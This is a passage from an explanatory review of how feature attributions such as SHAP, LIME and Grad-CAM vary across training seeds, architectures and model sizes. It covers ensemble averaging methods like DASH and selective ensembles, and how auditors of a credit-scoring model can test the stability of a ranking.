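Some of the misses may have occurred only because the network relied on the background, but Nishankar and colleagues also found that the final feature map in EfficientViT was much flatter than in another transformer, which leaves Grad-CAM less spatial variation to map. A difference between the Grad-CAM maps of ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 is therefore weak evidence that the networks use different parts of the image.

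Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used a test that depends less on how the heatmaps look. They computed a heatmap from one network, gradually revealed the highest-scoring regions in a blurred copy of the image, and measured how confident a second network became. Across 5,000 photographs, networks of the same type were generally the most similar. Regions chosen with older convolutional networks were effective at raising confidence in every type of network, but regions chosen with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, were less effective for the older networks. Jiang and colleagues infer that the older networks use fewer features, most of which the newer ones also use.

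One study counted how many incomplete sets of an image's patches still gave a network at least half of its original confidence. Transformers and ConvNeXt had thousands of such sets per image, while most other convolutional networks had hundreds. The contrast between convolution and attention was not the main cause of this difference. Changing the normalisation, the step that rescales a network's internal values, cut the number by about 78% in both a transformer and a ConvNeXt model. Transformers that had learned partly by imitating a convolutional network also behaved more like one. An auditor who knows only that a developer replaced a convolutional network with a transformer can't predict how the attributions will change.

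*The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) finds a similar division between the internal representations of convolutional networks and transformers. But two networks can represent an image differently and still compute the same function, so this division doesn't establish that their attributions differ.

### Small and large models

Developers often replace a large language model with a smaller one from the same family to save money. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the two smaller models had almost equal accuracy, 89.0% and 89.1%. The researchers listed each model's top three words and divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. This overlap averaged 0.32 with SHAP and 0.17 with LIME.

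Two lists score 0.2 if they share one word and 0.5 if they share two. Random lists from a 25-word input, the typical length here, would average about 0.08, so agreement was low but above chance. However, Rai and colleagues did not compare models of the same size from different training runs. Meta trained each size separately from scratch, so the figures include the effects of both seed and size. The CamemBERT models described earlier disagreed strongly even though they were all the same size.

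Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, found much closer agreement. They gave language models a question with several passages, removed one passage at a time, and measured how much each removal lowered the probability the models assigned to a 70-billion-parameter model's answer. Scores from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated highly with those from the large model. The half of the passages that a small model scored highest included 90% of the important ones.

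Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. An answer usually depends on one or two passages that the others can't replace, whereas the evidence that two questions match is spread over many words. Liu and colleagues also had every model score the same answer, so the attributions all explained the same output.

Attributions can change with model size simply because the prediction changes. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines cases in which a small language model preferred a wrong word to the right one. When a larger model corrected the error, the attribution scores shifted so that every part of the prompt favoured the right word. When larger models did not correct it, the scores were distributed over the prompt in almost the same way at every size.

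### Does agreement point to the data or to a shortcut?

If a linear model, a tree model and a network all rank the same feature first, the ranking is unlikely to be a quirk of one architecture. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, averaged the heatmaps of more than 80 image classifiers. For photographs of birds, the average matched the bird's outline better than any single network's heatmap. More accurate networks also tended to have heatmaps closer to the average, with a correlation of 0.91 when the heatmaps were made with LIME.

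Here the agreement seems to reflect real evidence, since the species depends on the bird, not the branch it sits on. But Li and colleagues could check the consensus against human-drawn outlines, and a lender has no equivalent for its applicants. The 80 classifiers also learned from the same photographs, so their attributions are not independent evidence. If an irrelevant feature predicts the label throughout the training data, as surgeons' ink marks did for skin cancer, many architectures may learn to use it.

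The study of image authenticity contains a likely example. When Re Depaolini and Hasson masked small parts of each image, the resulting maps were nearly uncorrelated between most architectures. The exception was VGG16 and VGG19, two very similar convolutional networks, whose maps had a correlation of 0.35. They were also the only two that predicted authenticity almost entirely through image quality. Once the researchers controlled for quality, the correlation between their predictions and people's authenticity ratings fell from about 0.55 to almost zero.

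Thackshanaramana proposes scoring the reliability of individual cases by the average correlation between several models' attributions, and suggests reporting an explanation with confidence when the score is above 0.7. When the score from four models was above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. The score therefore helps predict whether another model trained on the same data would have a similar attribution. But a shortcut that all five models learned from that data would also get a high score.

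To detect a shortcut, researchers need cases where it no longer predicts the outcome. For the bird classifiers, they could paste each bird onto another species' usual background. If the networks then predicted the other species, their earlier agreement would have come from relying on the background.

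## Averaging attributions over many models

To keep a feature ranking from depending on one random seed, an analyst can train many networks with different seeds, calculate attributions for the same person with each, and average the scores for each feature. Researchers call such a group of models an ensemble. Averaging reduces the scatter that the seeds cause, but it can't expose a shortcut that every network has learned or remove a systematic difference between two architectures.

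Shapley values are additive, so averaging several networks' SHAP scores, all computed with the same reference sample, gives the exact SHAP scores of a model that outputs the mean of the networks' outputs. The same is true of gradients and integrated gradients, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives.

### How many models an average needs

Let Δ again be the mean gap between two features' scores over many training runs, and σ the standard deviation of that gap from run to run. Averaging M independent runs leaves the expected gap at Δ but divides its standard deviation by √M. The chance that the averaged scores put the two features in the wrong order, meaning the opposite of their long-run order, is therefore about

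Φ(−√M · Δ/σ).

Suppose the expected gap Δ between two features' attributions is half of σ, the gap's standard deviation across models. A single model then gives the wrong order 31% of the time. When attributions are averaged over 11 models, the expected gap is √11 × 0.5 = 1.66 standard deviations above zero, and the chance of the wrong order falls to about 5%. Caraker and colleagues solve the formula for the number of models, M, and find that about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models are needed for a 5% error rate, so halving the gap quadruples the number of models.

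| Δ/σ | 1 model | 11 models | 25 models | 100 models | Models needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.05% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 5% | 0.6% | below 0.01% | 11 |
| 0.15 | 44% | 31% | 23% | 7% | 121 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

Even if an average over 11 networks has a 5% chance of putting two features in the wrong order, a second analyst who trained 11 new networks would get the opposite order about 9% of the time, because either average can be wrong.

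Nobody knows Δ and σ in advance, so Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating them from five models. Five are too few for close pairs, because the estimated ratio Δ/σ has a standard error of about 0.45. A pair with a true ratio of 0.15 could easily have an estimated ratio of 0.6, and the formula would then give 8 models instead of 121.

The last row of the table covers features that are equally important on average. As M grows, their averaged scores get closer together, but each feature remains equally likely to come out slightly ahead, so the two should be reported as tied. Caraker and colleagues prove that averaging produces an exact tie if the ensemble is balanced, meaning each feature dominates in the same number of models. Random seeds rarely give an exact balance, so software that sorts the averages will still list one feature above the other. The analyst therefore needs a rule for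 declaring ties, such as the tests for unstable pairs in the next section.

The median is an alternative to the mean. A few badly trained networks can't shift it far, but if the scores are normally distributed, it needs about 57% more models to reach the same precision.

### DASH and its headline result

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, built a full procedure for boosted trees around this average, called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). Boosted trees can produce unstable rankings for a reason specific to boosting. If the first tree splits on one of two correlated features, it removes much of the signal they share, and later trees tend to keep favouring the feature used first.

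DASH trains 200 models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree may use only a random 10–50% of the features, which forces different models to rely on different members of a correlated group. DASH then discards models that perform clearly worse than the best one. From the rest, it selects up to 30, starting with the best performer and repeatedly adding the model whose use of the features differs most from those already chosen. It calculates TreeSHAP scores for the selected models and averages them. Finally, it reports how much each feature's scores varied across the models.

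Caraker and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 50 times per dataset and measured stability as the average Spearman correlation between the resulting global rankings. They compared it with picking the best of 30 tuned models, and with averaging 30 models that had the same settings but different seeds:

| | Simulated data, correlation 0.9 | Breast cancer | Superconductors | California housing |
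|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.958 | 0.376 | 0.840 | 0.969 |
| Average of 30 seeds | 0.977 | 0.862 | 0.924 | 0.977 |
| DASH | 0.977 | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.978 |

Plain averaging over seeds accounts for most of the improvement. DASH's selection step adds little, since models drawn at random from the same filtered pool scored 0.919 on breast cancer and 0.968 on superconductors. DASH's remaining advantage seems to come from varying the settings, but its average then includes models with settings that a lender might never choose. An average over seeds describes the procedure the lender uses.

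The single-model figure of 0.376 also overstates the effect of the seed, because the best of 30 tuned models can have different settings in each repetition as well as a different seed.

Averaging worked less well when the simulated outcome contained squared terms and interactions. At a correlation of 0.9, the stability was 0.887 for DASH, 0.857 for the average over seeds and 0.811 for the best single model. Caraker and colleagues suggest that models that learned different interactions add noise to the average.

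According to the summary of Caraker and colleagues' later paper on the impossibility theorem, averaging at least 25 models reduces the flip rate to below 1%. The text attributes this figure to a simulation, but the caption of the corresponding plot describes the curve as variation in the scores, which is a different quantity. Another simulation in the paper found flip rates of 3.1–3.8% with 25 models. The breast cancer data contradict the headline more clearly. These are the flip rates for worst perimeter and worst area, the least stable pair, next to the rates that the formula predicts for the paper's estimate of Δ/σ, 0.15:

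| Models averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 44.8% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |
| Formula | 44% | 42% | 37% | 32% | 23% | 14% |

Averaging ten models made no difference, and 25 still left a flip rate of 30%. The drop to zero at 50 is probably an artefact, because the experiment had only 50 trained models to draw from. If each ensemble was drawn at random from those 50 without repeats, every ensemble of 50 contained the same models, so the flip rate had to be zero. The paper's own formula requires about 120 models for this pair.

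Results on credit data were mixed. On German Credit, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate of one unstable pair from 40% to zero. On Taiwanese credit card data, the average flip rate among correlated pairs was 4% with 25 models, but still 16% for the bills from two neighbouring months.

Averaging over more models also can't make up for limited data. In the paper on first-mover bias, Caraker and colleagues combined seven simulated samples with seven model seeds. Compared with the best single model, DASH reduced the variation due to the model seed by 86%, but the variation due to the sample by only 31%. An average over thousands of seeds could therefore produce a stable ranking of features that a new sample of applicants would reverse.

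### Averaging heatmaps

For images, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much of a heatmap survives retraining. They trained 30 networks per architecture, which differed in their initial weights and batch order, and computed the mean and standard deviation of every pixel's score. Their signal-to-noise ratio divides the overall size of the mean map by the overall size of the standard deviations. Averaging n maps multiplies the ratio by √n, or about 5.5 for 30 networks. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on photographs from ten classes, this gives:

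| Method | One network | Average of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 2.1 |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 3.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 5.5 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 12.9 |

At a ratio of 0.59, two networks' maps for the same photograph have an expected similarity of only about 0.25, on a scale where proportional maps score 1 and unrelated maps score 0. The expected similarity rises to about 0.9 for two separate averages, each over 30 networks' maps.

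Fixing the initial weights did not remove the need for averaging. In one comparison, it raised the gradient's ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, because the order of the batches still varied.

Woerl and colleagues focused mainly on research that uses a classifier to learn about something else, such as which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. An average suits that purpose better than a single map, though it still depends on the architecture and training settings. Woerl and colleagues also suspect that some of the variation between maps comes from networks relying on different features of the same object. If half of the networks recognised a dog by its head and half by its coat, the average map would highlight both, even though no single network used both.

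### Getting more from each trained network

Training 30 or 120 networks can take a lot of computation. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested two ways to build a useful ensemble from fewer networks. On each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their initial weights, then drew small groups from them.

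The first method, weight perturbation, makes many copies of a trained network, adds small random numbers to the weights or biases of one layer in each copy, and averages the copies' outputs. It requires no further training, and it improved agreement mainly when applied to the first layer, where the features enter the network.

The second method, mode connectivity, uses the nearly flat paths between trained networks that Garipov and co-workers found. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of two networks, a curve between them is

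w(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1 and θ determines how the curve bends. An analyst can pick many values of t, treat each point on the curve as a network, and average the results. Ley and colleagues trained the endpoints of each curve together, at about the cost of training two networks separately.

They measured how often two independently built ensembles gave a person the same top five features with the same signs. On HELOC, a dataset about home equity loans, single networks almost never agreed in this sense when the attributions were gradients. A plain average needed 12 trained networks to reach about 40% agreement, while a combination of the two methods needed only two. The gains were smaller with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. These are the results for ensembles built from four trained networks:

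| Dataset | One network | Plain average | Both methods combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 18% | 39% | 55% |
| German Credit | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| Adult (incomes) | 63% | 75% | 81% |
| Credit card default | 29% | 54% | 58% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 39% | 60% | 62% |

Plain averaging produced most of the improvement on every dataset, though the two methods added another 16 percentage points on HELOC. Many people's lists on HELOC and German Credit would still change if the lender built a new ensemble.

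The perturbation experiments also show why agreement is a poor target on its own. As Ley and colleagues added more noise to the weights, agreement could keep rising while test accuracy fell, so they limited the noise to keep the drop in accuracy to at most 1%. Without such a limit, the method could add so much noise that all the networks computed nearly the same uninformative function, and their attributions would match almost perfectly.

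### Ensembles that can abstain

Averaging always produces an answer, even when the networks disagree about a person. Black and colleagues designed selective ensembles, which can decline to classify such cases. Each of n networks, trained with a different seed, votes for a class. The procedure then calculates the probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the votes for the top two classes. If this probability is no higher than a threshold α, the ensemble returns the leading class; otherwise it abstains.

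With ten networks and α = 0.05, a vote of 9 to 1 is enough, because coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven only 2.1% of the time. A vote of 8 to 2 is not enough, because the probability rises to 10.9%. Five networks are too few, since coin tosses would produce a unanimous vote 6.25% of the time.

| Networks | Votes needed (two classes) | Abstentions, German Credit | Abstentions, six other datasets |
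|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 29% | 3–6% |
| 15 | 12 | 21% | 2–4% |
| 20 | 15 | 17% | 1–4% |

Black and colleagues prove that, for any input, the ensemble has a probability of at most α of returning a class other than the one the training procedure produces most often, which may itself be wrong. They also prove that if the average abstention rate is at most β, two selective ensembles differ on at most a fraction 2(α + β) of cases, including cases where one answers and the other abstains. For 20 networks on the Taiwanese credit data, with β = 0.023, the bound is about 15%. The measured results were much better. With ten or more networks, no test case in any of the seven datasets got different classes from different ensembles.

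The guarantee covers the predicted class, not its explanation. To explain a prediction, Black and colleagues averaged the networks' gradients for the majority class. Explanations from larger ensembles agreed more closely, and on average ensembling doubled agreement on their main measures. Abstaining raised agreement much further only where abstentions were common, as on German Credit, partly because the comparison then excluded the least stable cases. Watson and co-workers found that ensembles of clinical models still gave inconsistent explanations (see the section on clinical models).

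### Reporting a range or a partial order

The average of +0.25 and +0.10 is the same as the average of +0.18 and +0.17, so a mean can't show how much the models' attributions differ. Model class reliance, from Fisher and co-workers, gives the lowest and highest importance a feature has across the models in the Rashomon set. In the earlier linear example, where two features had a correlation of 0.98, each weight could range from about 0 to 1 with almost no loss of accuracy. From two such ranges, a reader would correctly conclude that the features shouldn't be ranked, but couldn't tell that when one weight is near 1, the other must be near 0.

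Dong and Rudin's variable importance cloud keeps that information by plotting every model as a point with one coordinate per feature. In the linear example, the points would form a thin strip along the line where the two weights add up to 1, which would show that the pair matters a great deal even though neither feature is indispensable.

Neither method accounts for variation from the data. The Rashomon importance distribution includes it by resampling the dataset many times, finding the near-equivalent models for each resample, and recording the distribution of a feature's importance over all of them. It is therefore better suited to questions about the world than about one lender's model. For neural networks, a range calculated from a sample of training runs may be too narrow.

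Laberge and colleagues report only the comparisons on which every good model agrees. They first keep the features whose scores have the same sign in all the models. Among these, one feature ranks above another only if its absolute score is at least as large in every model, so the ranking is a partial order.

One example uses five networks trained on artificial data with four features. In the true function, x₁ and x₂ have identical roles, x₃ has a smaller one, and x₄ has none. At a point where all four features have the same value, the average SHAP scores were 4.65 for x₂, 3.90 for x₁, 2.23 for x₃ and −0.15 for x₄. The average therefore ranks x₂ above x₁, although they should be tied. Four of the networks also ranked x₂ above x₁, but the fifth did not, and it had the second-lowest test error. The partial order puts both x₁ and x₂ above x₃, doesn't rank them against each other, and drops x₄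 because the sign of its score differs between networks.

Laberge and colleagues' partial order removes claims from the ranking by average score without adding or contradicting any, as long as the set of models it compares includes all the averaged models. If a feature's score has the same sign in every model, the absolute value of its average score equals the average of its absolute scores. A feature that is ahead of another in every model is therefore also ahead on average.

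For additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, agreement over the whole Rashomon set can be checked without listing its members. One example used additive models of house prices with errors up to $200 above the lowest. For the cheapest house, at $52,000, poor materials and a small ground floor were among the main reasons for the low price in all the models. The best-fitting model also attributed part of the low price to the missing garage, but the partial order omitted this feature because its attribution had the opposite sign in some equally acceptable models.

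This strictness becomes a problem in large ensembles, since one model with a different order is enough to remove a comparison. If two features have a flip rate of 1% and the runs are independent, 100 networks will all rank them in the same order only 37% of the time. Widening the tolerance also removes comparisons. Laberge and colleagues plot how many comparisons survive as the tolerance grows and choose a value just before the number falls steeply, though this choice still requires judgement.

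### An average explains an ensemble's decision

DASH doesn't change the deployed model. Caraker and colleagues stress that it changes only how an analyst explains predictions, but this is also the main objection to using it for individual decisions. In the running example, network A refused the applicant:

| Feature | Network A | Network B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.175 |
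| Debt-to-income ratio | +0.12 | +0.27 | +0.195 |
| Credit history | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Her debts rank first in the average, although income counted most in A, the network that refused her. The average accurately describes the two networks as a group, and with enough runs it would describe the lender's training procedure, but it does not faithfully explain A's decision. Caraker and colleagues recognise this problem for developers who need to debug a deployed model, and recommend reporting that model's own scores, with a warning about instability, alongside the average.

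The lender can remove the mismatch by running both networks on every application, averaging their probabilities, and comparing the average with the 0.50 threshold. The averaged SHAP scores would then be the exact attribution of the ensemble's output, which determines the decision. This multiplies the computation for each prediction by the number of networks, and a newly trained ensemble could still rank features with similar scores differently.

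The attribution also has to match the way the ensemble combines its members. A selective ensemble decides by counting votes, and a tiny change in the input almost never changes a vote, so the gradient of the vote count is zero nearly everywhere. The averaged gradients that Black and colleagues compare therefore describe the networks' average score rather than the vote count that determined the class.

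Averaging absolute scores also breaks the link between the average score and the score for a model that averages the networks' outputs. Suppose missed payments score +0.3 for an applicant in half of the networks and −0.3 in the other half. The signed scores average to 0, which is correct for the averaged model, but the absolute scores average to 0.3. Caraker and colleagues use signed scores in the DASH procedure but define the average with absolute scores in the impossibility paper, so two analysts who both say they used DASH may have calculated different averages.

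A lender that wants to deploy a single network could instead try to make training itself produce consistent attributions. One way is to minimise

prediction error + λ × (squared distance between the network's attributions and a target),

where the target might be the average attribution from an earlier ensemble. The final network's own scores would then be close to the average, so the lender could explain its decisions faithfully without running an ensemble.

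In the linear example with a correlation of 0.98, two runs with different starting weights reached (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) after 100 steps. A penalty with λ = 0.1 that pulls the weights towards their average, (0.5, 0.5), would bring them to about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53). The scores would be nearly equal, but the rankings would remain opposite, so the lender would still have to report a tie.

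Such a penalty also gives the developer influence over the explanation. Identical predictions can have very different explanations, as with the two credit models from Anders and co-workers. A developer could therefore choose a target that leaves out an embarrassing feature and train every network to match it. The networks' attributions would then agree because of this training, so an auditor could not treat their agreement as evidence about the data.

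## How to audit a model when its attributions depend on the training run

An auditor might want to know what the lender's deployed network relies on, what the lender's training procedure tends to produce, or which facts about applicants predict default. For the refused applicant, the deployed network A ranks income first, while network B, from another training run, ranks debts first. A faithful attribution of A still shows what that network relied on in her case. But it can't show that the training procedure usually produces networks that put income first, or that low income predicts default better than heavy debts.

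### What evidence each question needs

| Question | Evidence | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| What does the deployed model rely on? | Attributions of that model, and tests that change its inputs | Estimator noise |
| What does the training procedure tend to produce? | Attributions of many retrained models | Too few runs, or runs that share data |
| What matters in the world? | Accurate models of several kinds, new data, and experiments for causal claims | Errors that all the models share |

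*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) identifies three reasons an estimate of permutation importance can differ from the truth. The average model from a training procedure can differ systematically from the true relationship. A single model differs from that average because of its seed and data sample. The estimate differs from the model's exact importance because it uses a finite number of cases, which is a form of estimator noise. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) applies the same distinction to SHAP.

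Molnar and colleagues consider it appropriate to audit one fixed model using a confidence interval that covers only estimator noise. Such an interval can be very narrow, but it doesn't show how much the attributions would change if the model were retrained. In their example, one random forest trained to predict wine quality gave alcohol and sulphates almost equal importance. Over 15 refits, alcohol was clearly more important, so a near-tie in one model can hide a ranking that is stable on average.

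Moving from models to the world requires the models to be close to the best possible predictor. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, define a feature's importance as the rise in error when the feature is unavailable. For squared error, they show that

importance in the fitted models − importance in the population = (excess error without the feature) − (excess error with it),

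where excess error is the gap between a fitted model and the best possible one with the same inputs. The two kinds of importance agree in large samples if both fitted models approach their best possible versions faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases.

In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) doubt that neural networks usually meet this condition. They cite convergence rates slower than n^(−1/(d+2)) for d features, although hidden structure in the data can speed up convergence. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data at a rate of n^(−1/4), and 4,096 times as much with ten features and a rate of n^(−1/12).

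The recommended approach is to combine the models first and then measure the importance of each feature in the combined model. The order makes no difference for signed SHAP scores, but it can matter a great deal for importance based on error. In the earlier linear example, the best weights were (0.5, 0.5) and the features had a correlation of 0.98. Suppose two training runs produce the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each model's error is 0.01 higher than that of the best model. The best model without x₁ has an error 0.0099 higher than the best model with both features, so the true importance of x₁ is 0.0099. Measured against either single model, its importance is 0.0099 − 0.01, or about zero. Averaging these two importance scores still gives about zero, but averaging the two models gives the best weights and an importance of 0.0099.

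Even this number measures prediction, not causation. To separate the causal effects of two correlated features, researchers have to change one of them in the world, ideally without changing the other. According to a formula that Caraker and colleagues derive, an intervention that leaves a correlation of 0.9 between the features needs 100 times as many observations as one that removes the correlation completely.

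### Separating the model from the measurement

An audit should start with a written claim, such as "income outranks the debt-to-income ratio for this applicant in network A" or "income ranks first for this applicant in at least 90% of training runs". Thirty features give 435 pairs to compare, and an auditor who looks through all of them before choosing a claim will find some striking differences by chance.

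The auditor then freezes the applicants, the output to explain, the reference sample and any sampled coalitions, so that only the model varies. But every attribution now contains the error of the same reference sample. Repeating the comparison with a second frozen sample shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of sample.

To measure estimator noise, the auditor reruns the attribution method on network A, say 20 times, with fresh reference cases each time. Income leads the debt-to-income ratio by 0.13 in A. If this lead has a standard deviation of 0.06 across reruns, a single rerun would reverse the order only about 1.5% of the time. If the lead has a standard deviation of 0.10 across retrained networks that each get fresh reference cases, subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of √(0.10² − 0.06²) = 0.08 due to differences between the networks.

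To retrain the model, the auditor has to repeat the lender's whole procedure for producing it. If the lender trains ten networks and deploys the best, the auditor has to train ten and choose the best in each run. The auditor should check each chosen model's accuracy on the same held-out cases before comparing attributions.

It is best to vary the seed alone first and the data afterwards. Runs that differ only in seed are independent of each other, but they describe the procedure on one dataset. To learn what would happen with new applicants, an auditor usually has to resample the existing ones, and the resulting models resemble each other too much because they share cases. Molnar and colleagues therefore replace the usual factor of 1/m in the variance of an average over m refits with

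1/m + (number of test cases / number of training cases).

With 15 refits that each train on 63.2% of the cases, the correction makes the variance about ten times as large and the interval about three times as wide. In the paper's simulations, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the procedure's true average importance only 21–68% of the time. The correction raised this to 59–99%, which is still too low in many settings. The paper recommends about 15 refits, because further refits of the same data narrow the interval without adding much information.

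The software by Burk and colleagues supports both kinds of audit, depending on whether the user supplies a trained model or an untrained one with a resampling plan. If the claim covers other architectures, the auditor needs several training runs of each one.

### The Z-test and its threshold

Caraker and colleagues propose a test for whether an order between two features is reliable. The analyst trains M models, calculates the difference D between the two features' global scores in each, and divides the average difference by its standard error:

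Z = |mean of D| / (s/√M),

where s is the standard deviation of D across models. They treat a pair as unstable if Z is below 1.96 and as stable otherwise.

On the breast cancer data, the test flagged 47 of the 435 pairs, and all 47 had flip rates above 10%. But between 162 and 168 pairs had flip rates that high, depending on which of the paper's counts is used, so the test missed more than 70% of them. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.89 between Z and the flip rate. Part of that correlation arises because both are calculated from the same scores, and even random scores gave −0.56.

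The test misses so many pairs because Z measures how precisely the analyst knows the average difference. Adding models makes the average more precise, but it doesn't make the models more consistent with one another. With 25 models, Z = 1.96 means the average difference is only 1.96/√25 = 0.39 standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 35% of models, or Φ(−0.39), have the minority order.

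| Models | Average difference / s at Z = 1.96 | One model has the minority order | Two models disagree | Z needed for a 10% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 19% | 31% | 2.9 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 35% | 45% | 6.4 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 42% | 49% | 12.8 |

The paper gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the flip rate above the threshold, apart from a correction that shrinks as M grows. This contradicts its formula, Φ(−Z/√M), which gives the 35%. The 2.5% is roughly the chance that an average over 25 new models would have the opposite order. A lender that deploys such an average can use the test as it stands, but one that deploys a single network can't, because that network's ranking can flip even when the average is stable.

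The threshold is also too lenient for the five models the paper recommends for a first check. With so few models, s is uncertain, and the test statistic for two features with no average difference would exceed 1.96 about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

Counting the flips is simpler and does not assume a normal distribution. Even if income leads in all 25 runs, the true flip rate could be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a flip rate above 5% takes 59 runs without a flip.

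Caraker and colleagues argue that the global test is also a conservative screen for individual explanations, because local scores vary at least as much as global ones. But suppose that in every run, income dominates for half of the applicants and debts for the other half. The two features are then almost tied globally and could swap ranks often, even though no applicant's explanation changes. An auditor who cares about one applicant should count flips in that applicant's scores.

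### Can one model reveal its own instability?

Caraker and colleagues also offer a screen that needs no retraining. It compares how often the trees in a single boosted-tree model split on each of two features, and flags the pair if the frequencies are too similar to tell apart.

On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs it flagged were unstable, so its precision was 94%, but its recall was only 27%. Precision was 100% on two small medical and chemical datasets, 67% on a crime dataset with 126 features and 48% on a housing dataset with 76. The paper attributes the lower precision to sparse split counts in data with many features, but that can't be the whole explanation, because precision was also only 50% on a diabetes dataset with ten features.

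A flagged pair is a good candidate for further tests. The paper's workflow also treats single-model SHAP as reliable if the screen flags nothing, which is unsafe when the screen misses almost three quarters of the unstable pairs. Neural networks have no splits to count, so the screen doesn't apply to them.

A theorem in the same paper suggests that good shortcuts will be hard to find. If the average difference between two features is Δ and its standard deviation is σ, any method that learns about them only by training models needs at least σ²/(8Δ²) models to distinguish the difference from a tie reasonably reliably. For Δ/σ = 0.15, the minimum is six models, while the Z-test needs about 250. The proof doesn't cover methods that use other information, such as gradients or the curvature of the loss, although Caraker and colleagues conclude that these cannot replace retraining. For example,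 someone who knows that a logistic regression has a single best solution, and that the software finds it, can certify without retraining that the seed has no effect.

### Groups, ranges and ties

When two features swap ranks between runs, their combined score may still be stable. For the refused applicant, income and the debt-to-income ratio together contribute +0.37 in both network A and network B, compared with +0.05 for her credit history. An auditor could report the combined score as the contribution of her financial position, add that income's share ranged from +0.10 to +0.25, and state that which of the two features ranks higher is unresolved.

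The auditor has to add the signed scores before taking absolute values. In the linear example, weights of (1.1, −0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) both give a signed total of 1 for a person with x₁ = x₂ = 1, but the absolute scores add up to 1.2 in the first model and 1 in the second.

Caraker and colleagues group features with correlations above 0.5. They suggest disclosing the group's total and the estimated flip rate, and describing the order within the group as unstable and its members as interchangeable. The last description may be fair for the training procedure, but the features are not interchangeable in network A, and the applicant could be misled if she acted on it. Zhao and Williamson allow a feature to belong to several groups and measure each group's importance by leaving out all of its members together.

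### Confirming a finding by changing the inputs

An attribution is a summary, and the auditor can check it by running the model on changed inputs. The applicant earns $3,200 a month and pays $1,600 on her debts, a ratio of 50%. Raising these to $4,000 and $2,000 changes her income but not the ratio. Cutting her payments to $1,280 lowers the ratio to 40% without changing her income. A raise without new debts changes both. All three applications are realistic, and together they show how network A responds to each feature near her case. To check her SHAP scores more closely, the auditor would change each feature to typical values from the reference sample, because those scores compare her with other applicants.

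Shuffling a feature across applicants is a cruder intervention, because it separates values that normally occur together. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) describes an alternative in which the model is retrained with the feature shuffled and then tested on the original, realistic inputs. But retraining produces a new model, so the result describes the training procedure or the data, not the deployed model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose shuffling a feature only among people who match on the others. This keeps the inputs realistic and the model fixed, but it measures only the model's reliance on information that the other features do not contain.

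### Is an audit for proxy discrimination a coin flip?

A proxy is a permitted feature that can stand in for a protected one, as a postcode can for race. Caraker and colleagues claim that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are "provably unreliable under collinearity", meaning strong correlation between features. Their theorem covers the case where the proxy is correlated with an unprotected feature, such as income, and the two have similar average importance. In that case, an audit of one model flags the proxy with probability ½, and audits of two separately trained models reach opposite conclusions half the time.

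The probability is exactly ½ only if the average gap between the two features is zero and the distribution favours neither side. The theorem's stated condition is much weaker: for a single model, with the paper's usual cut-off of 1.96, it allows an average gap of up to 1.96 standard deviations. At a gap of 1.9, the more important feature leads in 97% of runs. The paper's figure of 12.5% for the chance that an audit is right about all three such proxies requires each probability to be ½ and the three results to be independent.

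A more basic objection is that the randomness comes from training, not from the audit. Two auditors who compute exact SHAP scores for the same deployed network, with the same reference sample, will get the same scores. If retraining moves the postcode from third to eighth in the ranking, and the attributions are faithful, then the model's reliance on the postcode has changed too. Caraker and colleagues, by contrast, write that the conclusion depends on the seed and not on the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute. Their theorem is still a good reason not to clear or condemn a lender's whole procedure based on one run.

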